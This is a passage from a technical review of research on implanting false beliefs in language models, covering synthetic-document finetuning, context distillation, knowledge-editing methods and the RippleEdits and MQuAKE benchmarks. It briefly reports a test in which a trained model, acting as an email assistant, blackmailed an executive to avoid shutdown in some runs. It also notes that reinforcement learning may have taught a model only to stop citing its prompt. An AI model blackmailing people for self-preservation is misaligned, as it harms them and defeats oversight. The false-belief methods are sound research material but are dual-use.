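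The theorem also shows only that every context has a matching weight change at each token. Nobody has proved the converse, that every weight change has a matching context, and the claim that enough prompting can equal training depends on it. The theorem would still hold if training on 40,000 documents put a model in a condition that no prompt could reproduce.

Goldwaser and colleagues also note that showing a weight change can reproduce the effect of a context doesn't show that the model runs any such learning algorithm when it reads a prompt. Infinitely many other updates would give the same output, and the researchers chose rank-one changes partly because these are easier to interpret.

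There is some evidence that the implicit updates resemble learning. If we add the context one token at a time, the formula gives a series of weight changes. Dherin and colleagues show that we can write this series as gradient descent, though they admit that this is true of any series of additions, given a suitable choice of loss. In a more informative experiment, they took a small transformer trained on linear regression and either put examples in its context or finetuned it on the same examples. The error fell in similar ways, and the implicit and actual weight changes pointed in similar directions. But a small transformer doing linear regression is very different from a language model given a claim about someone's mother tongue.

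### Evidence and priors

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) present a statistical version of the view in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They compare examples in a prompt with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. The vector is the average activation on text that shows some trait, minus the average on text that doesn't.

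They treat the model as weighing a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, against its absence. Under Bayes' rule, the log odds after seeing some evidence are the prior log odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. In their account, examples in the context supply evidence, while steering shifts the prior. With $N$ examples and steering of strength $m$, this becomes

$$\log \text{odds} = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

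Here $b$ is the model's starting position, $a$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the two effects, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less than the one before.

This equation makes predictions that can fail. The probability of the persona should follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, with little change at first and then a rapid rise. Stronger steering should also produce an S-shaped curve. And because the effects add up, steering should change how many examples the model needs before the persona becomes more likely than not:

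$$N^* = \left[-\frac{am + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For instance, let $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds cuts this to 9, and steering that subtracts 3 raises it to 81. A modest shift in the prior can replace a lot of evidence, which is the sort of trade-off "a difference of degree" implies.

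Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. After up to 128 questions with answers in the persona's style, the model answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. The researchers fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.98, and the predicted tipping points correlated with the actual ones at 0.97. A high correlation is easier to get with smooth curves and four fitted constants, but predicting the tipping points is a fair test.

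The equation stops working when steering is too strong, and in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. A bigger problem here is that the evidence is about personas and steering rather than facts and weight edits. Steering is partly comparable to a weight edit, since adding the same vector at a layer for every input amounts to changing a bias, but training on documents changes far more than a bias.

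If we extend the account to implanted facts anyway, training on false documents would raise the prior for the falsehood, and a false prompt would supply evidence for it. This fits some of what Slocum and colleagues found. Plausible facts, which start with a higher prior, were easier to implant, and a search result moved trained and untrained models by similar amounts.

The Bayesian equation fits less well with the warning experiment, in which belief in prompted falsehoods mostly disappeared and belief in trained ones barely changed. The equation has no term for this difference. If a prior and a body of evidence produce the same odds, they are interchangeable, and the same warning should affect both equally. A richer Bayesian model could include the reliability of sources, so that a warning discredits the evidence without changing the prior. But then a prompted fact has a source that can be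 discredited and a trained fact has none, which looks rather like a difference in kind.

### Moving a context into the weights

If prompting and training are versions of one process, it should be possible to convert a prompted fact into a trained one. The simplest approach is to store the implicit updates. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, computed these updates for a sample of inputs and solved for the single matrix closest to all of them.

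On a small version of Gemma 3, this worked well for instructions. With the prompt gone, the patched model still added and multiplied lists of numbers without error, and it translated French words correctly 93% of the time, against 97% with the prompt. It did worse at naming the capitals of countries, getting 48% right, against 79% with the prompt. It recalled 91% of an invented dictionary of 32 entries, but accuracy fell a lot when the questions used a different template. Targeted edits have the same weakness, probably because both methods fit a fixed matrix to one set of inputs and then apply it to all inputs.

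Context distillation is more flexible because it uses ordinary training. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the context. Another copy, the student, doesn't, and training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ until its predictions match the teacher's:

$$\min_\theta \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, y_{<j}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<j})\big)$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $y$ is a training text, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of next-token predictions are. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines success as the student behaving as if the context were still there.

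*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to use the method to teach models facts. The researchers gave the teacher a one-sentence definition, such as that Dracula is a horror television series, and trained the student on five short continuations of it. They then tested inferences, such as whether "Dracula makes me" should continue with "scared". Training raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these easy questions from 33% to 65%, about the same as the 64% it scored with the definition in its prompt.

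Sentences from Wikipedia were harder. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text less surprising. For the open model GPT-Neo, distillation lowered perplexity from 31.0 to 25.3, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 21.9. Finetuning on the definition alone lowered it only to 28.5. Distillation transferred about 60% of the prompt's benefit, more than twice as much as finetuning did.

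Distillation worked less well for falsehoods. On false statements from CounterFact, the distilled GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer 79% of the time on the original wording and 68% on paraphrases, compared with 100% and 95% for ROME. Distillation did less damage to neighbouring facts than ROME, but still a great deal. Its success rate was probably lower because the student learns only to imitate the teacher, and a false sentence in the prompt may not always change the teacher's answer.

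Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tried a simpler variant with 75 invented news items. One item defined the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$. Models that had only trained on the news did poorly on questions about its consequences, while all but the smallest did well with the news in the prompt. The researchers then had each model write questions about each item and answer them with the news in the prompt, and finetuned it on the questions and answers alone. After this, larger models did nearly as well in mathematics and coding as they had with the news in the prompt.

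When Park and colleagues left the news in the context during this training, however, the model learned almost nothing, an effect they call contextual shadowing. Since the news already makes the answers easy to predict, training has little error left to correct and barely changes the weights. The prompt and the weights are substitutes in this respect, since either can supply the fact needed to predict the answers.

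Later work mostly concerns which texts the student should learn from. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) splits each document in two and trains the student to predict the second part without seeing the first. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's predictions on them. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reached 75% accuracy on new knowledge with this kind of training when the teacher saw only the article, and 89% when the teacher also saw the answer.

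But *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that learning from the student model's own answers was consistently worse than learning from the teacher's text for injecting knowledge from documents. Learning from the student's answers was least efficient for content that the student couldn't have predicted. Implanted falsehoods are probably an extreme case, because a student that already associates Darrieux with French will hardly ever write "English" for the teacher to reinforce.

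These methods can move much of a prompt's effect into the weights, but it is less clear that they deepen the belief. A student that exactly copied the prompted model would also tend to drop the false fact after a warning. However, the student has no prompt to discount, so it might keep asserting the fact where the teacher would drop it. Padmanabhan et al. and Park et al. tested recall and inference but not resistance to challenge, so their results don't show which happens.

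### A model trained to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger keep the false fact in the system prompt, inside the special tag, and train the model's weights so that it treats the fact as knowledge. They call this method prompt-conditioned SDF. Unlike ordinary SDF, it doesn't need a separate training run for each set of falsehoods.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 10,000 false facts across 31 subjects, and had other models write hundreds of documents for each fact. The training loss covered each document but not the tag before it, so the model learned to write as if the tag's contents were true. Contextual shadowing probably helps, because the fact is already in the tag, so the model has little need to store it and can instead learn the general habit of treating the tag's contents as true.

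Some training documents had true facts in the tag, which kept the model from treating the tag as a sign of falsehood. The training data also paired the original model's answers with ordinary requests that had no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, to keep the model's behavior normal when it had no fact to use. Without these additions, the model expressed the false beliefs more than half the time even when the prompt had no tag.

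The main measure is the belief rate, the share of answers that act on the fact without naming the tag or the system prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about 100 facts not in the training data, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, was 0.09 before training. It rose to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000.

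The first hundred facts therefore produced most of the rise, and each further tenfold increase added about 0.1. Part of the early rise reflects a change in how the model talks about the fact. In a related test, the original model went along with the tagged fact 30% of the time, but only 8% of the time without citing the prompt.

The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and about 0.6 after 4,000. The trend is the same, but the model needs many more training facts to believe unfamiliar kinds of claims.

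Some of the answers look like recall. In one example, the system prompt included a tagged fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When the trained Qwen model was asked how old the company was, its reasoning included "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995".

### How it compares with training on one fact

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about a single falsehood. For most kinds of fact, the prompt-conditioned model did nearly as well as these models on questions about a fact's implications and on rough numerical estimates that depend on it. It did worse on practical tasks, such as debugging code, because it cited the prompt much more often.

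It also fell short on every test for events after the model's knowledge cutoff, whereas ordinary SDF implants facts about such events most easily. The prompt-conditioned model had no other information about the event, so it tended to attribute the fact to the text it had just read.

The prompt-conditioned model's beliefs were also weaker under pressure. In the push-back test, a user first asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative references state the opposite. On a set of 80 facts, the original model still held the falsehood after both rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations. Putting the falsehood in the prompt raised this to 47%, but the models trained on one fact held out more often still.

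The prompt-conditioned model kept more of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones than the model trained with ordinary SDF. The researchers asked each model whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real or fictional, then compared the average probability of "real" for the two groups. A difference of 1 means perfect discrimination. They ran the test once with famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, and once with names they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite.

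| Measure | Original model | SDF on one fact | Prompt-conditioned SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real things against famous fictions | 0.992 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Real things against made-up names | 0.938 | 0.620 | 0.842 |
| Probability that a made-up thing is real | 0.008 | 0.343 | 0.116 |

An SDF model trained on a single falsehood put the chance that made-up things were real at about one in three. The prompt-conditioned model was trained on many more falsehoods and still did better, perhaps because it learned to depend on the tag in the prompt. These questions had no tag, so its false beliefs were switched off. That makes the comparison slightly uneven, but the ability to switch a belief off is a large part of the method's appeal.

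### Reading the model for signs of doubt

A model could learn to assert whatever the tag contains while still representing it as false. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle of the model into the words they make the model more likely to output. At each layer, they counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

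They took one reading just after the end of the tag, before any question. The original model averaged 0.534 such words per position for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, respectively. Models trained on one false fact gave 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for false facts implanted in other models. By this measure, the tagged fact looked like an implanted belief rather than a statement the model had recognised as false.

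But training had also reduced these words for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34. The model may have come to believe its system prompt more readily in general, or may only register fewer objections to it. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same results, which makes it less likely that the lens had stopped working. Still, in the prompt-conditioned model, a lower reading for a fact didn't predict that the model would hold on to it under push-back (a rank correlation of 0.03).

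### Rewarding the appearance of belief

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to try to stop the model from citing the tag. They repeatedly rewarded answers that acted on the false fact and never mentioned where it came from. This raised the belief rate further, to about the level of ordinary SDF on some tests, and raised the rate at which the belief survived push-back from 47% to 55%. But the model did slightly worse than before on questions that took the true fact for granted.

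The reward was almost the same as the belief rate, so Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag, and may not believe its contents any more deeply. This makes the higher scores harder to trust. In one of their failed attempts, the belief rate reached 1.0 because the model had almost stopped writing any reasoning and so had nowhere to mention the tag.

The lens and the push-back test are better evidence because the reward didn't target them directly. After reinforcement learning, the model more often gave up facts under push-back when their lens readings for falsity were higher. This is some evidence that the readings track a real difference between facts, though the pattern appeared in only one of the two trained models.

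### What the training adds

Prompt-conditioned SDF combines a prompt with trained weights. The same tagged facts rarely produced belief in the original Qwen3-8B, so the experiment shows that training can make a model believe a prompted fact more deeply. It doesn't show that ordinary prompts produce deep beliefs, or that a longer or cleverer prompt would have had the same effect.

The model used many of the test facts as if it had learned them in training, even though its weights contained no information about them. This counts against a strict division between prompting and changing the weights. How deeply a model believes a prompted fact seems to depend partly on how its weights lead it to treat prompts, and that varies by degree.

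In another experiment, the researchers trained a separate SDF model on each of several falsehoods, then trained one student to imitate each model's answers whenever the matching fact was in its tag. The student's belief rate came close to that of the SDF models. This method reverses context distillation by moving beliefs from the weights to the prompt, but it took too much compute to extend to thousands of facts.

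Results on a larger model are less encouraging. After training on 1,000 or more tagged facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of them, but it did so without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time, so it was mostly following the tag. The researchers also tested a version of this model, with reinforcement learning added, as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. Telling it that the mailbox was a real corporate account made no clear difference. It resorted to blackmail in 8 of 120 runs when the statement was in the tag, 13 when it was in the ordinary system prompt and 13 when there was no statement. The model had rarely suspected a test even without the statement, so there was little suspicion for a false belief to remove.

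## Do the consequences follow? What ripple-effect benchmarks show

A false belief about one fact should change a model's answers about related facts. If a model believes that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, it should also say that her mother tongue is a Germanic language and stop listing her among native speakers of French. The four views differ on when this will happen. If a targeted edit works like an adversarial attack, it should leave these related answers unchanged, whereas a fact given in the prompt should change them.

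Researchers mostly check this with two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE. Their original scores are history by now, since the models were GPT-3.5 and older, but newer work still uses the questions. (The term "ripple effect" has a second meaning. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use it for the damage that an edit does to unrelated facts.)

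### One edit, six tests

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They took 2,000 recently changed facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. The recently changed facts served as true updates for models trained before the changes. The researchers made the other facts false by swapping in the object of another fact with the same relation, such as replacing one capital city with another. They then used hand-written templates and rules for 54 relations to generate roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit, all within two steps of the edited fact.

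One of their examples adds a man named Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. The benchmark's tests are sentences to complete, but they amount to these questions:

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation holds in both directions |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
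| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same woman as before |

Preservation and relation specificity check that the edit hasn't changed too much, and the other four check that it has changed enough. The two kinds of compositionality differ in where the edited fact falls in the chain. In compositionality I, the model has to go from Prince to Carminowe and then to another fact about Carminowe. In compositionality II, it has to identify Prince as the subject of the question before it can use the edited fact.

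### The original results

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a separate network to turn an ordinary finetuning update into a more local one. Averaged over the six criteria, weight edits scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. These are the scores on GPT-2 XL for the four harder criteria, averaged over the three sets:

| Criterion | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | MEND (%) |
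|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

ROME's nearly equal scores on the two kinds of compositionality are surprising. Compositionality II questions don't contain Prince's name, the trigger for the edit, so ROME should do much worse on them. A likely explanation is that the edited model produces the edit's target, Carminowe, too often. Because Carminowe is the right answer to a compositionality II question, such a model will pass whether or not it can identify the founder of Paisley Park Records. Overproducing the name doesn't help with compositionality I, where the answer is a fact about Carminowe rather than the name itself.

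Models answered at least 86.8% of alias questions correctly in every setting, far above the 37% that Yao and colleagues found for ROME. The difference probably comes from the scoring. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions the model could answer beforehand, so the model already knew that both names belonged to the same person.

GPT-J edited with ROME passed 53.8% of logical generalization tests for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject. Another reason may be that training texts repeatedly state the old consequences directly when the subject is famous.

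When an edit failed a test, the model usually didn't return to the original answer. In 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, the model gave the original answer 20.5% of the time, declined to answer (with a word like "unknown") 45% of the time, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer 34.5% of the time. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the attack view, in which an edit changes one output and leaves the underlying knowledge intact. The edits did affect related facts, but mostly disrupted them without producing the right consequences.

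### A baseline that begins with "Imagine that"

The best scores in the study came from a baseline that put the new fact in the prompt and changed no weights. On LLaMA, it beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points across the three sets. On the random facts, for instance, LLaMA scored 82.5% with the prompt and 48.7% with ROME. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% with the prompt.

The wording of the prompt matters in interpreting this result, which looks like strong support for the view that models reason better with facts in the prompt. The prompt states the false fact in a form like "Imagine that [new object] would have been the mother of [person]". Cohen and colleagues chose this wording because a false fact can contradict what the model already knows. A model that answers correctly may therefore only be supposing that the fact is true, so the score is almost no evidence of belief.

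Even with this help, GPT-3 did poorly on logical generalization, scoring 31% on popular facts and 33% on recent ones. In a sample of 100 of its responses to these tests, it declined to answer 49 times, compared with 28 for LLaMA. Some of these refusals may be reasonable. If someone asks you to imagine that Prince had another brother, you can often reasonably reply that you don't know what else would be true of the brother.

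### MQuAKE and longer chains

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests chains of two to four facts drawn from Wikidata. It includes only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited link. ChatGPT wrote three wordings of a question about each chain, and a model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. One part of the benchmark uses false edits and another uses real changes, such as a new British prime minister.

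One three-hop question concerns the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and worked for Pixar, which is based there. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Since Watt worked for that university, the new answer is Beijing.

Before any edits, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the original questions about such chains. ROME installed 88% of the edited facts, as measured by direct questions, but the edited model answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions. MEMIT installed 96% and scored 7.0%. When the researchers prompted the model to write out its steps, ROME's score rose to 19.9% and MEMIT's to 11.8%. With the steps written out, the scores by length of chain were:

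| Method | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) | Four hops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original questions | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 |
| MEND | 11.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| ROME | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| MEMIT | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

On two-hop questions, the model edited with ROME did about as well as the unedited model had done on the originals, but its score fell sharply with a third hop. Questions with more hops also tended to need more edits, and 43% of the four-hop questions needed four. ROME scored 24% on questions that needed one edit and 5% on those that needed four, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop came from longer chains and how much from more edits.

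It is also odd that the unedited model did best on the longest chains. Many of them seem to end in an easily guessed answer. The answers to the published four-hop examples are Asia, English and Washington, D.C. If GPT-J guessed some of the original answers, 40.5% overstates how well it could follow a chain, and the fall after editing looks worse than it was. *PokeMQA* (2023) deals with lucky guesses by counting an answer only when every intermediate step is also correct.

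A two-hop score also combines two types of question that should differ in difficulty after a ROME edit, because the edited subject's name appears in the question only if the edited fact comes first. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore separates the 240 questions with the edited fact first from the 359 with it second. It also tests each fact alone, which helps to show whether a model failed to combine the facts or failed to recall them.

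Zhong and colleagues' alternative, MeLLo, keeps the edited facts in a list outside the model. The model breaks the question into smaller ones, answers each from memory, looks up the most similar fact on the list and checks whether it contradicts the answer. In one example, the model recalls that Ivanka Trump's husband is Jared Kushner and that Kushner is American. On the list, however, Kushner is a Canadian citizen, so the model changes its answer to Canada and then gives the capital as Ottawa. With one question's edits on the list, GPT-J scored 38.9%, almost exactly its score before any edits. With the edits for 3,000 questions on the list, it scored 14.2%, mostly because the search more often found the wrong fact.

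The benchmark has changed since 2023. In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues corrected their main set of 3,000 questions because some of the edits conflicted. When researchers install the edits for many questions together, one question's edit can change a fact that another question relies on. Older scores from large batches of edits are therefore not strictly comparable with newer ones. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) mentions two further subsets that others have added. It also reports accuracy for each wording of a question separately, which is a stricter standard than requiring a right answer to only one of the three wordings.

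### Editing the neighbours too

Newer editing methods score higher, most of them by changing more than one fact. GLAME uses a knowledge graph to find related facts, and ChainEdit derives them with logical rules. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach furthest, starting from the observation that changing the related facts that should change and preserving the others are parts of one problem. Across five existing methods on GPT-J, 63% of the related facts that should have changed did change, but 65% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

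Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), first makes a list of facts that should change along with the edit and a list of facts that should stay the same. ROME searches for one new value $v_*$. JNO searches for a value $v_i$ for every fact that should change, and it searches for all of them together by minimising

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

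The first term rewards values that produce the intended new answers $o_i^*$. The middle term keeps each value close to what the layer already retrieves for the key $k_i$, and it is stricter when $d_i$ is large, meaning that the key closely resembles that of a fact that should stay the same. The last term keeps two values close together when their keys are similar ($s_{ij}$ is large), since a single matrix can't easily map similar keys to very different values. JNO skips the edit if the values it finds still don't produce the intended answers, which happened for 3.7% of requests in a test on Llama 3.

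These are the scores on Llama 3 8B for 839 edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits, made in batches of ten. "Reasoning" covers the compositional questions.

| Method | Edit itself (%) | Logical generalization (%) | Reasoning (%) | Aliases (%) | Relation specificity (%) | Preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
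| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 66.4 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

JNO is clearly the best of these, but Huang and colleagues had every method in the table write in the same lists of neighbouring facts as extra edits. The scores therefore don't measure how far a single edit spreads, because each method also edited in some of its consequences directly. Even with these extra edits, ROME and AlphaEdit fail more than half of the reasoning questions.

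Attribution-based editing tries instead to put the new fact where later steps of reasoning will use it. In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied questions such as which country Mark Trumbo's sport comes from. They found neurons that respond to the unstated middle step (here, baseball) and activate other neurons, usually one or two layers later, that carry information about the answer. Switching off the 100 most important middle-step neurons in one layer of GPT-J cut performance by 46%, and doing the same in another layer cut it by 62%. ACE uses multi-hop prompts to locate both kinds of neuron and edit the layers that contain them.

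Yang and colleagues used only MQuAKE questions that the unedited model could already answer:

| Method | GPT-J, one edit (%) | GPT-J, four edits (%) | Qwen3-8B, one edit (%) | Qwen3-8B, four edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original questions | 99.7 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| ROME | 44.5 | 5.1 | 35.1 | 7.1 |
| MEMIT | 64.3 | 8.2 | 29.8 | 4.2 |
| ACE | 45.3 | 43.3 | 60.2 | 47.6 |

ACE's main advantage is on chains with several edits. With a single edit on GPT-J, it does only slightly better than ROME and much worse than MEMIT. The results on Qwen fit Dai and colleagues' finding that a model can store a fact in layers where later reasoning doesn't use it. If so, some failures on these benchmarks result from where an edit puts a fact, and a model might draw the consequences if the same fact were stored in layers that later reasoning does use.

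All of these models are small by current standards. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's scores rose with model size, from a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 to a 20-billion-parameter model, so ROME may well score higher on larger models.

### GradSim and where facts are stored

Some consequences follow much more often than others. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to tell which. Their measure, GradSim, compares an edited fact $x$ with a related fact $y$, each written as a question $q$ and an answer $a$:

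$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how nudging each of the model's weights would change the probability of an answer. The cosine is close to 1 if the two facts depend on the same weights in the same way, and close to 0 if they depend on different weights.

Some connection between GradSim and ripple effects is a matter of simple calculus. If a small step of size $\epsilon$ moves the weights along the gradient for $x$, the probability of $a_y$ changes by about

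$$\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)$$

so facts with similar gradients have to move together. But ROME and MEMIT don't take small steps along this gradient. GradSim also uses the original answers, while a ripple test looks for new ones. It was therefore an open question whether the measure would predict anything about real edits.

GradSim correlated fairly well with success on ripple questions in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, with correlations of up to 0.85 depending on the model, the editing method and the measure of success. It showed no significant correlation on questions whose answers should stay the same. Failed edits may account for part of the high figure. Qin and colleagues' results fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, and a gap between clusters can raise a correlation even if there is little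 pattern within each. They also stress that they haven't shown that shared storage causes the ripples. Huang and colleagues found a similar association in GPT-J for most of the five editing methods they examined.

The most informative cases are those in which how similarly two facts are stored doesn't match how they are logically related. After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should answer "Arabic" when asked what language he speaks, but it often answers "Syria". The gradient for the edited fact is more similar to the gradient for "Syria" as the answer to this question than to the gradient for "Arabic". The gradients for "is a citizen of" and "is not a citizen of" are also very similar, and edited models gave "Syria" for both. In a Chinese-English model, gradients for the same fact in the two languages were almost unrelated, and edits made in one language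 mostly did not appear in the other.

So an edit seems to spread to other facts that share the edited weights, and which facts share weights depends on wording and topic at least as much as on logic. Facts that imply one another tend to involve the same names, so a model may get a consequence of the edit right because the two facts share weights, without inferring one from the other.

### Getting back to Hogwarts

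If an edit leaves related facts in place, someone may be able to infer the removed fact from them. Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) tested this in *ThinkEval* by using AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, the American school in the same fictional world. The edit succeeded completely by the usual measure of efficacy.

Baser and colleagues then asked the edited model a series of simple questions. It could still answer Gryffindor when asked for Harry's house, and Hogwarts when asked which school Gryffindor belongs to. Before the edit, they had mapped 100 such chains of one to five questions leading from Harry to Hogwarts. Afterwards, 80 of them still led to Hogwarts at least some of the time, including 14 of the 20 two-question chains and 12 of the 14 five-question chains.

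Their measure of recovery compares the probability of getting through a chain before and after the edit. For a chain of $n$ questions, with $p_j$ and $p'_j$ the probabilities of the original answer to question $j$, it is

$$\frac{p'_1 p'_2 \cdots p'_n}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n}$$

If a model always gave both answers in a two-step chain before the edit and gives each 80% of the time afterwards, recovery is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The overall score averages recovery over chains, with more weight on short ones.

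A low recovery score doesn't necessarily mean that a model believes the edited fact. Over a larger set of 1,406 chains about various subjects, ROME had a recovery score of 0.13 on Llama 3 8B and AlphaEdit had 0.51. But ROME kept only 0.69 of the surrounding knowledge, compared with 0.89 for AlphaEdit. If a model no longer knows what Gryffindor is, it can't use Gryffindor to get back to Hogwarts, whether or not it believes the edit about Ilvermorny.

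### What should have followed?

The model may not have been wrong about Gryffindor. An edit that sends Harry to Ilvermorny doesn't determine whether he was never in Gryffindor, whether Gryffindor is a house at Ilvermorny, or whether he changed schools.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this difficulty affects the whole field. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed method for deciding which of these possible worlds is closest to the real one. More drastic falsehoods raise harder questions, such as whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock. An edit also comes without the source, evidence or conversation that people use to decide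 what a surprising claim implies.

The benchmarks' own examples have this problem. MQuAKE's answer about WALL-E requires James Watt to have created the film while working for the University of Glasgow. A model might more sensibly infer that anyone who created WALL-E worked for Pixar, but that would count as a failure on MQuAKE. In RippleEdits, Prince's mother is supposed to stay the same after he gains a sibling. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings share a mother, and that rule alone doesn't determine whether Carminowe acquires Prince's mother or Prince acquires Carminowe's. SDF avoids much of this because its documents describe the false world in detail, so the researchers have already decided most of the consequences.

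Undetermined consequences can't explain all of the failures, though. Hase and colleagues built a test with exact right answers. They generated sentences from Wikidata facts, trained a small language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit, the Bayesian model gives the probability each related fact should have. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these, so its edits generalised poorly even where the consequences were clear.

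### Failures that have nothing to do with the edit

A model may also fail a two-step question because it couldn't combine the facts even before the edit. GPT-J knew every link in MQuAKE's original chains and still got most of the questions wrong. With one edit per question and the steps written out, ROME on GPT-J scored 23.7% on Zhong and colleagues' questions, but 44.5% when Yang and colleagues kept only those that the unedited model could answer. The prompts also differed, so the filter may not explain the whole gap, but quite a lot of what looked like shallow editing was probably the model's difficulty combining facts.

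The filter only partly solves the problem. After an edit, the question depends on a different chain of facts, which the model may never have been able to follow. A better comparison would be a question that reaches the same second step from a real fact. Suppose an edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and the model then can't answer where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. That failure doesn't count against the edit if the model also can't answer when the question describes Watt by something he really invented.

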